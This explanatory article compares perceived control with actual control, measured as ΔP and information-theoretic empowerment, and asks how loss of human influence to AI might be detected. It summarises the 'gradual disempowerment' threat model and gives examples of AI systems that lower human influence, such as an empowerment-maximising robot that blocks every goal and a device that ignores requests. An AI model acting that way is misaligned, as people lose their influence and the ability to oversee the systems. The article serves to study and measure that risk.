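# Perceived control and actual empowerment as measures of human influence

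## Felt control, actual control and why both are measured

Perceived control is a person's belief about how much their choices affect outcomes. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, usually through ratings or survey answers. Actual control is how much a person's choices affect what happens, whatever the person believes about it. The two often agree, but either can be high while the other is low, so a measure of one is not a reliable measure of the other. The risk of confusing them is greatest with large institutions such as an economy or a government, where it is easy to survey people but hard to see the effects of their choices.

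### A button and a light

A simple laboratory task separates felt control from actual control. On each trial, a person chooses whether to press a button, and a light then comes on or stays off. The experimenter has set the odds beforehand and so knows how much the button matters, while the person has to work it out from experience. The psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the best-known version in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* recounts that their students could press as often as they wanted and afterwards judged how much control they had had over the light.

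Suppose someone sits through 40 trials and presses on half of them, with these results:

| | Light comes on | Light stays off | Probability of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | 15 | 5 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Button not pressed | 5 | 15 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The standard measure of control here is the contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). It is the probability of the outcome when the person acts minus its probability when they do not:

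ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press) = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

ΔP can range from −1 to +1. A negative value is also a form of control, since pressing makes the light less likely. At zero, pressing makes no difference. Msetfi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, used two settings with a ΔP of zero. The outcome occurred 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other, with or without the action. The 75% setting is more misleading because the light follows three presses in every four, as in the table, and only the trials without a press show that it comes on just as often anyway.

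People are generally fairly good at judging how much control they have. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that their ratings follow quite subtle changes in ΔP, the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome. The ratings also rise when the outcome is frequent, even when ΔP is zero. Reporting more control than one has is called the illusion of control.

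ΔP does not capture everything that "control" might mean. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, give the example of a child who picks one of two closed hands without knowing which one hides a sweet. If the sweet is equally likely to be in either hand, choosing left succeeds as often as choosing right, so ΔP, the difference in success rates, is zero. Yet the choice determines what the child gets, which it would not do if both hands held a sweet. Cramer et al. therefore prefer a "make-a-difference" metric, which for a single choice is the share of pairs of options that lead to different outcomes. Two options with different outcomes score 100%. If two of three options lead to the same outcome and the third leads to a different one, two of the three pairs differ and the score is 67%.

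In a test of the metric, almost 500 students chose among lettered options that supposedly determined whether they would do a boring task for 2 minutes or 20. They did not know which letter led to which duration. Students offered two different letters rated their control at about 26 out of 100, while those offered two identical letters averaged 3 if asked before choosing and 13 if asked after. With three or more options, the difference was no longer significant. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between ratings and the metric was only 0.14.

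Cramer and colleagues conclude that people who had control underestimated it, but this conclusion depends on accepting their metric. A student who can change the outcome but cannot steer towards the shorter task might reasonably answer 26 rather than 100. Being able to alter what happens is different from being able to get what one wants, and a question about "control" does not make clear which ability to rate.

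### Skinner's distinction

By the 1990s psychologists were using more than a hundred terms for control and related ideas. The developmental psychologist Ellen Skinner sorted them in *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (1996), which much later work still follows. She distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Objective control is the actual conditions, including contingency. Subjective control is what the person believes about those conditions. Experiences of control are the feelings a person has while trying to bring something about or prevent it. In the light task, ΔP describes objective control, the rating at the end records subjective control, and the experience of control is what the person feels as they press and the light comes on.

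Everyday English uses "feeling in control" for both a belief and an experience. In a chapter for Reich and Infurna's collection *Perceived Control* (2017), Skinner distinguishes them with two borrowed phrases, "I can do it" for the belief and "I am making it happen" for the experience. Researchers who study action call the experience the sense of agency, the feeling during or just after an action of having caused it and its effects. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian point out that people can feel in control of a task when they objectively have no control over it. Skinner's account suggests that this can happen because an experience of control depends not only on the real contingency between action and outcome, but also on what the person did and how they interpret the result, for instance as skill or luck.

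Her chapter also divides perceived control into two beliefs. To think that they control an outcome, a person has to believe that some action would produce it (contingency) and that they are capable of that action (competence). A smoker may be sure that quitting would improve their health but equally sure that they cannot quit. That smoker reports little control, and so does one who could quit easily but thinks it would do no good, so a single survey question gives both the same score. ΔP has a similar gap because it compares acting with not acting without measuring whether the person is able to act. For a button that works perfectly, ΔP is high even if the person cannot reach the button and so has no control.

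### Four combinations

Because belief and fact can vary separately, there are four ways for them to combine:

| | High actual control | Low actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived control** | Turning up a working thermostat at home | Pressing a lift's "close door" button that does nothing |
| **Low perceived control** | Ignoring a working button at a pedestrian crossing, in the belief that it is a dummy | Waiting on a platform for a delayed train |

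CNN has reported on real "placebo buttons" in lifts and at crossings, which do nothing when pushed. Ellen Langer, the Harvard psychologist who pioneered the idea of the illusion of control, told CNN that taking some action gives people a sense of control, and that this feels good. People who read such a story can easily make the opposite mistake and underestimate their control, for example by deciding that all crossing buttons are fake and not pressing one that works.

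Both mistakes tend to persist because they hide the evidence that would correct them. Someone who presses on every trial never fills in the bottom row of the table of counts, so they cannot learn that the light would have come on anyway. Someone who never presses leaves the top row empty and cannot find out that the button works. The second mistake also leaves real influence unused. Skinner's review describes people who believe control is impossible as withdrawing and giving up, while those who believe they have control take action and persist through setbacks. If they don't have it, persisting leads to repeated failure.

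Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, set people's actual control and measured their perceived control separately. They exposed young adults to bursts of noise and unpleasant electric shocks. For 50 participants, pressing the correct key stopped the burst. For 80 others, the keys did nothing, although the researchers had told them that correct presses would work. Everyone rated their control five times during the session, so the researchers could compare each person's perceived control with their actual control.

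One reason to record perceived control for its own sake is that, in the same experiment, participants' ratings of their control predicted their emotional reactions even after accounting for the control they actually had. *Sense of control buffers against stress* relates this to a wider pattern in which people's views of their situation often predict their well-being better than an objective classification does, for experiences as different as pain, loneliness and social rank. A survey of perceived control can therefore measure something important even if it measures influence poorly.

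### Why researchers want an indicator of human influence

A survey question about control costs little to ask and takes seconds to answer, so a statistical office can put it to a sample of a whole population every year. No comparable measure exists for actual control. Msetfi and colleagues note that to diagnose an illusion of control, an experimenter has to know the real degree of control and be able to adjust it, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory.

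The bottom row of the table is again the problem. ΔP requires the probability of the outcome when the person does not act, which is seldom available in everyday life. Nobody repeatedly accepts and declines the same job to compare the results. Records of what people did and what followed are a weak substitute, because other causes may have affected the outcome. Msetfi and her co-authors mention a person adjusting the heating in a room, where the room itself and the central heating system also affect the temperature. If that person turns the dial each morning just before a timer starts the boiler, warmth will follow the action every day whether or not the dial works.

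Measuring influence over institutions also requires deciding whose choices to count. In an electorate of millions, a single ballot almost never changes the result, so its ΔP is close to zero even in a healthy democracy, although the voters together decide the result. A citizen who reports having little influence over the government may be describing their own ballot accurately, but we can't tell from that answer whether the electorate as a whole still has its power.

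ΔP also deals with one action and one outcome at a time, while people have many possible actions and care about many outcomes. Empowerment, a broader measure from information theory, is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry into later states of the world or into what the person later observes. It measures actual control without asking anyone how they feel.

An argument about artificial intelligence has made the case for such a measure more pressing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In their account, people influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers,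 officials and soldiers. If AI systems came to do most of this work, institutions would lose much of their reason to serve people. Deliberate action would also become less effective, since a strike has little force against a firm that can replace the strikers with software. Losses in one area would then spread to others, as when companies use their economic power to shape laws and public opinion.

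One proposed precedent is states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The analogy is suggestive, but those states still rely on human officials and soldiers, so it cannot show what would happen without them. Critics also dispute the larger argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the mechanisms behind two such gradual scenarios, including this one.

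People could lose influence without noticing, so measures of perceived control could miss the loss. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off and public services may even improve. Elections continue and politicians still take the formal decisions, but they increasingly turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. Voting would feel much as it does now. Survey scores for perceived control could stay level, or rise with prosperity, while votes made less difference.

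Kulveit and his co-authors call for ways to detect and quantify the loss of human influence, but concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. Their candidate indicators include AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular content created by humans, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these track how much AI systems do or how hard their workings are to follow, which is related to human influence but not the same. For example, AI could produce most of a country's output while voters still firmly controlled policy. One indicator, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes, does concern actual control, but it is probably the hardest to measure.

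Some evidence already suggests that felt control can move in different directions for different parts of life. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many said the chatbots had made them more capable of shaping their own lives, but they generally did not feel more able to affect government, the labour market or the technology itself. The sample was small and consisted of keen users, and the researchers warn that the personal gains may not reflect material ones. If the pattern is common, a survey that asks people about control over their own lives could record an improvement while their influence over institutions declined.

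## Measuring actual control as empowerment

Empowerment extends the idea behind ΔP to any number of actions and outcomes, using mathematics that Claude Shannon published in 1948 to describe communication lines. The person's action is the message, and the world is the line that may garble it. If someone who saw only the outcome could work out what the person had done, the action made a difference.

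### From uncertainty to capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, as does a light that comes on half the time. A light that comes on 75% of the time is easier to guess, so it has only 0.81 bits, and a light that is always on has none. This measure of uncertainty is called entropy, and its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum is over all possible outcomes and p is the probability of each.

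Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and an outcome O:

I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the action, and H(O|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. In the 40-trial example, the person pressed on half the trials and the light came on in half of all trials, so H(O) is 1 bit. Once we know whether they pressed, the probability that the light came on is either 75% or 25%, which leaves 0.81 bits. The mutual information between press and light is therefore 0.19 bits.

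That figure depends on the person's habits as well as on the button. Someone who pressed on 90% of trials would bring it down to 0.07 bits, and someone who always pressed would bring it to zero, because the light cannot reflect a choice that never varies. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied the idea to an agent's actions and what it later senses, and gave the result its name:

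Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;O)

Here p(a) is the probability of taking each available action. For this button the best mix is half presses and half pauses, which gives an empowerment of 0.19 bits. If you used the light to send yes-or-no messages to a friend over a long exchange, each message would take a little over five trials to get through reliably, compared with one trial for a perfect button.

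The same calculation for several buttons gives:

| P(light \| press) | P(light \| no press) | ΔP | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these buttons have a ΔP of 0.50 but different capacities. One turns the light on with probability 0.5 when pressed and 0 when not pressed, so a lit light proves that the person pressed. For the other, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so neither result proves whether the person pressed. The first button reaches its capacity when the person presses on 40% of trials. The light then comes on 20% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether the person pressed reduces this to 0.40 bits on average, so the capacity is 0.32 bits.

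Capacity also shrinks much faster than ΔP when influence is weak, as the 0.55-and-0.45 button shows. It has no sign, so a button that made the light less likely, with a probability of 0.25 when pressed and 0.75 when not, would still have a capacity of 0.19. The two measures fully agree only about when there is no control, in which case both are zero.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A remote control that reliably selects any of eight channels gives 3 bits. When results are uncertain, a computer can find the best mix of actions by starting with all of them equally likely and repeatedly shifting probability towards those whose results differ most from the average.

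All of this requires the true effects of actions. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect or from a coincidence. If the heating dial were disconnected, and its owner turned it on exactly the half of days when the timer ran the boiler, the records would show a full bit of mutual information, though the dial's capacity is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey of the field also titled *Empowerment*, therefore define the measure by what happens when someone sets the action independently of everything else, as an experimenter would. (Putting in the effects that a person believes their actions have gives subjective empowerment instead.)

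### Choices the analyst makes

One person in one situation can have many empowerment scores, because the formula leaves several things open. The most obvious is the time horizon, which *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes as the essential free parameter of the approach. Salge and colleagues illustrate its effect with a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst dead ends, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most central squares, where it can reach 46. Over one step, a tiny closed cell can score the same as an open field. Over 100 steps, the agent could get from any square to any other, so every square would score the same.

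For people, the right horizon depends on the kind of influence being measured. A worker who resigns has little effect on their employer by the next morning but may have a considerable effect within a year. In some physical systems the dynamics suggest a natural horizon, as the 2017 paper found, but nobody has shown that an economy or a government has one.

The analyst must also decide which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if we count what the reader feels and sees during the turn, but not if we count only which page is open at the end. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit by adding a "sensor" to the formula, a filter that selects which parts of the future to include.

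A careless choice of observations can make an empowerment score meaningless. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, computed empowerment for a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze with cheese at one end and a shock at the other. A standard version of the maze combines position, reward and a clue into 24 possible observations. Every action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start, before the animal has learned anything about where the cheese is. They had to build a simpler maze, with four observations, to get a score that rose when the animal consulted the clue.

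Klyubin and his co-authors count only influence that the agent can perceive. In their grid-world experiments, an agent that can push a box but cannot sense it scores the same as if the box were not there. This measure suits a study of how animals evolve useful senses, but it is a poor fit for political influence, because citizens' votes may change the lives of people they will never meet. A study of political influence would do better to count effects on the state of the world, whether or not the voter can perceive them.

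Finally, the person may or may not be able to react along the way. Most published calculations are "open-loop", meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing what happens. "Closed-loop" versions allow each action to depend on what has happened so far. For the child choosing between two closed hands, with the sweet equally likely to be in either, a choice made in advance gives 0 bits of influence over getting the sweet. If the child can peek first, the figure is 1 bit.

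An analyst who knows where the sweet is could also credit the child with 1 bit even if the child doesn't peek, by computing empowerment separately for each location and averaging the results. Salge and colleagues note that this average is never lower than the figure for someone who doesn't know the situation. The two figures correspond to the two meanings of control that Cramer and colleagues' students may have had in mind, being able to change the outcome and being able to steer it.

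### Influence over things people want

None of these choices requires the analyst to ask what the person values. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a measure that would work for a bacterium as well as a chimpanzee. But Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that a measure of human power should reflect people's ability to attain their goals. They propose a measure based on capability. For each goal a person might have, it takes the probability that they would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. It then raises each probability to a power ζ (zeta), adds the results and takes the logarithm. Someone who could attain any one of k goals for certain would score log₂ k.

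The buttons show how this measure differs from capacity. If the two possible goals are light and darkness, ζ is 1 and there is no discounting, the score is log₂(1 + ΔP), so both buttons with a ΔP of 0.50 score 0.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham argue that ζ should be above 1, because a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. With their suggested value of 2, the 0.75-and-0.25 button scores 0.17 and the 0.5-and-0 button scores 0.32, because not pressing the second guarantees darkness. Their measure also allows for people's mistakes, because it uses a model of how people behave, whereas capacity assumes the best possible use of every option. However, someone has to supply that model and the list of goals.

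Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third quantity. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and what subsequently happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching events. They prove that

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

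The upper limit holds because a goal affects events only through the person's actions, and empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the way the person actually chooses. The argument for the lower limit uses a hypothetical observer who guesses that the person's goal was the one they attained. If people usually attain the goals they pursue, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts that success rate into a minimum number of bits.

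If a person with the 0.5-and-0 button wants light half the time and darkness the other half, and presses only when they want light, they succeed on half their attempts at light and all their attempts at darkness, or 75% overall. That success rate guarantees at least 0.19 bits of revelation. The actual revelation is 0.31 bits, and empowerment is 0.32 bits.

These limits work in only one direction. A person needs at least 2 bits of empowerment to be sure of attaining whichever of four separate goals they choose, so a lower score rules that ability out, but a high score doesn't guarantee that they can attain any of the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls respond. In one arrangement, the robot blocks all four goals but leaves seven switches working. The person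 can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight options at each of the three steps, which gives 9 bits. In the other arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals. There are only 13 possible histories, one for reaching each goal at each step and one for never reaching any, so empowerment is 3.7 bits. An AI system that maximised human empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement, in which the person can't reach any of their goals.

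Goal revelation has its own weakness, because it doesn't measure whether people get what they want. If an interface with two possible goals delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal, it scores 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each request produces the other result, the person never gets what they want, but the score is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knew about the swap could read the goal just as easily.

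Such cases are artificial, so the researchers also generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, counting every outcome as a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits and goal revelation 0.50. Within each group of 50 situations, the one with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation 58% of the time, against 2% by chance. Empowerment was a fair guide to goal revelation, but the simulation had no useless switches or swapped wires. Real life has many equivalents of useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is.

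They also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that an analyst could estimate from a working system's logs, using how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and the average number of listed goals an interaction satisfies, intended or not. With four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one goal satisfied per interaction, revelation must be at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. The logs would have to record what each person was trying to do, which few systems can determine for certain.

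### An AI between the person and the world

When a person acts through an AI system, their choice reaches the outcome in two stages:

person's choice → instructions reaching the AI → outcome

Scholarpedia's article *Mutual information* loosely states a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, as the rule that later processing cannot add information. The outcome therefore cannot carry more information about the person's choice than the instructions did. Suppose someone has eight plans for their savings in mind, but the AI's form accepts only "cautious" or "bold". A choice among eight plans could carry 3 bits, but the form lets only 1 bit through, and even a highly skilled AI cannot recover the rest from that answer.

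Losses at each stage also compound. If an AI misreads 15% of yes-or-no instructions, and the equipment it operates does the opposite of the AI's command 15% of the time, each stage has a capacity of 0.39 bits. The final outcome matches the person's choice 74.5% of the time, and the capacity from choice to outcome is 0.18 bits.

This ceiling depends on the person's instructions, so it can be higher than the influence they have unaided. Someone using the 0.75-and-0.25 button has 0.19 bits of influence over the light. If they can instead say "on" or "off" to an AI that always understands and succeeds, they have 1 bit. An AI can therefore greatly increase a person's influence if it receives clear instructions and follows them.

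However, a person can get good results without having any influence. A heating system that has learned somebody's favourite temperature can set it before they say anything. If the system also ignored later requests, the person would be comfortable but have no influence over the temperature. For the inequality to hold, "instructions" must include everything through which the person's current choice reaches the AI, such as a camera that records them reaching for the dial.

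The simple chain also assumes that instructions flow in one direction. When the person watches the results and corrects the AI, each instruction depends partly on earlier outcomes, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the ordinary inequality no longer applies. They replace it with one based on directed information, which adds up how much the person's actions so far help predict each new state, beyond what earlier states already predict. The limit then applies to the whole exchange. Three rounds with a two-option form can carry up to 3 bits, enough to pick any of the eight savings plans. Removing the chance to reply can therefore reduce a person's influence even if the AI follows the first instruction perfectly.

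### Choices that other people or systems have shaped

Klyubin and colleagues introduce empowerment by imagining an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Wilson and colleagues call this the free choice assumption and illustrate its effect with a footballer. A player with the ball can send it to many places, so potential empowerment is high. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one place to send it, so what they call actual empowerment is much lower.

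Counting only what people are likely to do would lower the scores of people with settled preferences. The simulated animal that always goes for the clue and then the cheese would have an actual empowerment of zero throughout, although nothing stops it from going elsewhere. Keeping the free choice assumption avoids that result, but the score then stays the same whether people's choices are their own or somebody else's doing.

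If an app tosses a virtual coin to choose whether to advise its user to press the 0.75-and-0.25 button or leave it alone, and the user always complies, the coin determines every press. The user's empowerment over the light is still 0.19 bits, and so is the mutual information between their actual presses and the light. Both calculations start from the press, so what led to it doesn't affect them.

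To detect the app's role, we have to measure influence in the other direction, from the world to the person. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as its capacity to be shaped by what it observes, and proves that this equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. In the example, the app has one bit of influence over the user's presses. If the user followed its advice only 85% of the time and did the opposite otherwise, it would have 0.39 bits.

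Reading a map or taking a doctor's advice also lets the world shape what a person does, so high plasticity does not prove manipulation. Abel and colleagues suggest that something with no plasticity would not count as an agent. They also prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, because the information passing between an agent and its environment is divided between the two directions. Plasticity and empowerment are both measured in bits, which do not show whether advice is good or bad, or whether a person was persuaded or tricked.

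Empowerment is therefore not a complete standard for judging surveys. A person facing the seven useless switches has 9 bits of empowerment but might report having no control, and they would be right as far as their goals are concerned. The user of the coin-tossing app might report as much control over the light as someone who decides each press alone, and because their empowerment scores are identical, the scores would give no reason to doubt that report.

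## Believed control and true control in one formula

The capacity formula needs only one input, the probability of each outcome after each action. An analyst can take those probabilities from the world or from a person's beliefs about it, so the same formula gives one figure for actual control and another for believed control. Wilson and colleagues call these objective and subjective empowerment:

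Objective empowerment = capacity computed from p_true(outcome | action)

Subjective empowerment = capacity computed from p_believed(outcome | action)

Believed control and true control are both in bits here, so we can compare them directly, which we can't do with a survey rating of 70 out of 100 and a capacity of 0.39 bits. The probabilities in the formula are harder to obtain. In a small simulation, researchers know the true effects of every action and can read the simulated agent's beliefs from its program. Wilson and his co-authors note that researchers usually don't know the true effects in large, complex environments. With people, researchers also have to infer the beliefs from answers or behaviour.

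### What a person can actually do

Objective empowerment can include options that people don't know how to use, and subjective empowerment can include options that don't exist. Wilson and colleagues therefore name a third quantity, true empowerment, which is what an agent can actually do. It would have to account for false beliefs and for preferences, which limit the actions a person would ever choose. Accounting for preferences separates actual from potential empowerment, as in the example of the footballer in front of an open goal.

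The paper gives no procedure for calculating true empowerment. If a measure uses the true effects of actions but counts only the actions the person would choose, the animal that always goes for the cheese scores zero, however easily it gets what it wants.

A simpler quantity, usable control, avoids that problem by measuring success. It is how often a person gets the outcome they want when they act on their own beliefs in the real situation:

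Usable control over an outcome = p_true(outcome | the action the person believes is best for it)

The person chooses an action based on their beliefs, but the result depends on how the world actually works. Usable control is close to the quantity behind Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is the person's chance of attaining a goal. Their measure, however, takes the person's behaviour from a model, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their own results apply to the real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

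### A maze and a game without false beliefs

Wilson and colleagues' simplified T-maze shows how knowledge affects empowerment. A simulated animal has two moves and can go left, go right or visit a cue. A coin toss decides which arm holds cheese and which holds a shock, and the cue shows where the cheese is. Both arms are traps, so an animal that enters one keeps observing whatever it found there.

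| Situation | What the three actions lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right: cheese or shock, with equal odds. Cue: a sign | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| In a trap | The same observation every time | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | Cheese, shock or the sign again, each from a different action | log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right have the same odds, so they count as one action. Once the animal has seen the sign, it can tell the two actions apart. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment, and that an agent also needs some empowerment to explore. An animal in the trap can't learn anything, because nothing it does changes what it observes.

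The cheese stays in the same place throughout, so the rise from 1 bit to 1.585 bits comes entirely from what the animal has learned, as with the child who peeked at the sweet. The maze therefore shows how missing information limits empowerment. The researchers set the animal's beliefs about the effects of its actions to the true values, so subjective and objective empowerment are the same at every step, and the maze can't show what happens when false beliefs make them differ.

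Small changes to the maze would make the animal's beliefs false. If an animal in the trap believed that it could still leave, its subjective empowerment would be positive while its objective empowerment was zero. If the sign pointed to the shock and the animal believed it pointed to the cheese, the animal would walk into the shock every time, yet its subjective and objective empowerment would both be 1.585 bits.

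Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) tried a related formula on people in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*. They define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. For each place a person might need to reach, their measure takes the probability of getting there with the best available action. It then combines these probabilities, with an adjustable setting that favours either places the person can certainly reach or places they can possibly reach.

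In 132 trials, 71 participants chose which of two virtual rooms they would rather be in when a gold coin appeared at a random spot. The measure best explained the choices of 50 participants and predicted more than 80% of decisions. Another 17 participants seemed to choose based on the number of actions available. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, a fuller account of the work, reports that the measure predicted preferences in two experiments, in which people prepared to seek rewards or avoid punishments.

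Two thirds of the 50 people leaned towards possibility and one third towards certainty. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power gives extra weight to goals that people can attain reliably, which matches the minority's preference. An AI system that used it might therefore rank situations differently from the people it was meant to empower.

This experiment doesn't test false beliefs either. The formula assumes that people know the effects of their actions, or believe they do. Participants also knew that the experimenter would pick the best action in whichever room they chose, so a mistaken idea about which action to take would not have hurt their results. And they chose rooms for a task; they didn't report how much control they felt.

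### Four buttons

The four hypothetical buttons below show what happens when belief and fact differ. Their figures are calculated, not taken from an experiment. The person at each button sometimes wants light and sometimes darkness. Pressing has no downside, and they do whatever they believe makes the outcome they want more likely.

| Button | True chance of light (press / no press) | Believed chance of light (press / no press) | Objective empowerment (bits) | Subjective empowerment (bits) | Gets light when they want it | Gets darkness when they want it |
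|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, but believed to work | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0 | 0.39 | 50% | 50% |
| Working, but believed weak | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 85% | 85% |
| Working, but believed to work in reverse | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 15% | 15% |
| Working, with a correcting device the person hasn't noticed | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 95% | 15% |

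The last two columns give usable control. For the dead button, it is 50% whatever the person believes, because nothing they do affects the light. If they learned that the button was dead, they could stop pressing it and might look for another switch, but the button still wouldn't affect the light.

The person who thinks the working button is weak has far more control than they realise. Even a weak button is worth pressing if pressing is free, so the mistake matters only when pressing costs something. Suppose the light is worth $1 to them and each press costs 30 cents. They believe that pressing raises the chance of light by 20 percentage points, which is worth only 20 cents, so they don't press, and the light comes on 15% of the time. In fact pressing raises the chance by 70 points, worth 70 cents, so they lose an average of 40 cents each time they don't press.

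For the button believed to work in reverse, the two empowerment figures match, but the person gets what they want only 15% of the time. They press the button when they want darkness and leave it alone when they want light. Capacity has no sign, so the figures can match even when the belief is wrong. The error does show up in ΔP, which the person believes is −0.70 but is actually +0.70.

The gap between the two empowerment figures is also a poor measure of how much a false belief harms a person's results. The gap is widest for the dead button, where knowing the truth wouldn't improve their results. There is no gap for the button believed to work in reverse, yet knowing the truth would raise their success rate from 15% to 85%.

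The correcting device, which is similar to those used in laboratory experiments on machine help, usually turns the lamp on when the person hasn't pressed, and makes a press slightly more reliable. Pressing now changes the chance of light by only 10 percentage points, so objective empowerment falls from 0.39 bits to about 0.02. Yet someone who always wants light, and so always presses, now gets it 95% of the time instead of 85%. They would notice the loss only if they wanted darkness, which they now get 15% of the time instead of 85%.

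*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) distinguishes steering from luck. It gives the example of a state in which rewards arrive whatever a person does, so the person has no steering. Most of the 95% success rate is luck in this sense, because the light would have come on 85% of the time without a press. An analyst can't separate steering from luck using usable control alone, and also needs to know what would have happened if the person had acted differently.

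Experience could even make this person's beliefs about their influence less accurate. Someone who always presses will see the light come on 95% of the time and may raise their estimate for pressing from 0.85 to 0.95, but their estimate for not pressing stays at 0.15 because they never try it. Their subjective empowerment would then rise from 0.39 to 0.55 bits, even though the device has removed nearly all their influence.

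### When people don't use the control they have

The button believed to be weak closely resembles learned helplessness, a failure to escape or prevent something bad after experiencing it earlier without being able to control it. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) count an animal as having control over an outcome whenever ΔP is not zero.

Their main experiment, from 1967, used three groups of eight dogs. The first group could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel with their noses. The second, "yoked" group received the same number, length and pattern of shocks, but their panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put all the dogs in a box where jumping over a barrier ended the shock. Six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped, while the other two groups did well. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the shocks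 alone could not explain the difference.

Between 1965 and 1969, researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks, and about two thirds failed to learn to escape. Only about 5% of dogs without that experience failed.

Jumping always ended the shock, so a dog choosing between jumping and staying put had one bit of empowerment over the shock. The yoked dogs were physically able to jump, and occasionally did so between trials. Maier and Seligman argue that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference and carried that belief into the new box. If so, their subjective empowerment and usable control were both close to zero.

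Success did not always correct the belief. Maier and Seligman describe a student who, after facing unsolvable problems or inescapable loud tones, tried a series of anagrams that all followed the same pattern. The student solved the third one but failed the next eight.

Hiroto (1974) adapted the dog experiment for people. Some participants could stop a loud noise by pressing a button and others could not. In a later test, the participants could stop a tone by sliding a knob to one side, and the correct side changed from trial to trial. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) describe the results as parallel to those in animals.

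Animals can't report their beliefs, so other explanations are possible. Maier and Seligman considered whether the yoked dogs had learned movements that interfered with jumping, and whether severe stress had used up a chemical the brain needs to start movement. They presented evidence against both explanations.

Later research has challenged part of their theory. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review that covers the neuroscience of control, describes strong evidence that animals and people expect to have no control by default. When the brain detects control, it suppresses the helpless response. On this view, people have to learn that they have control, so even those with no history of failure might not use the control they really have.

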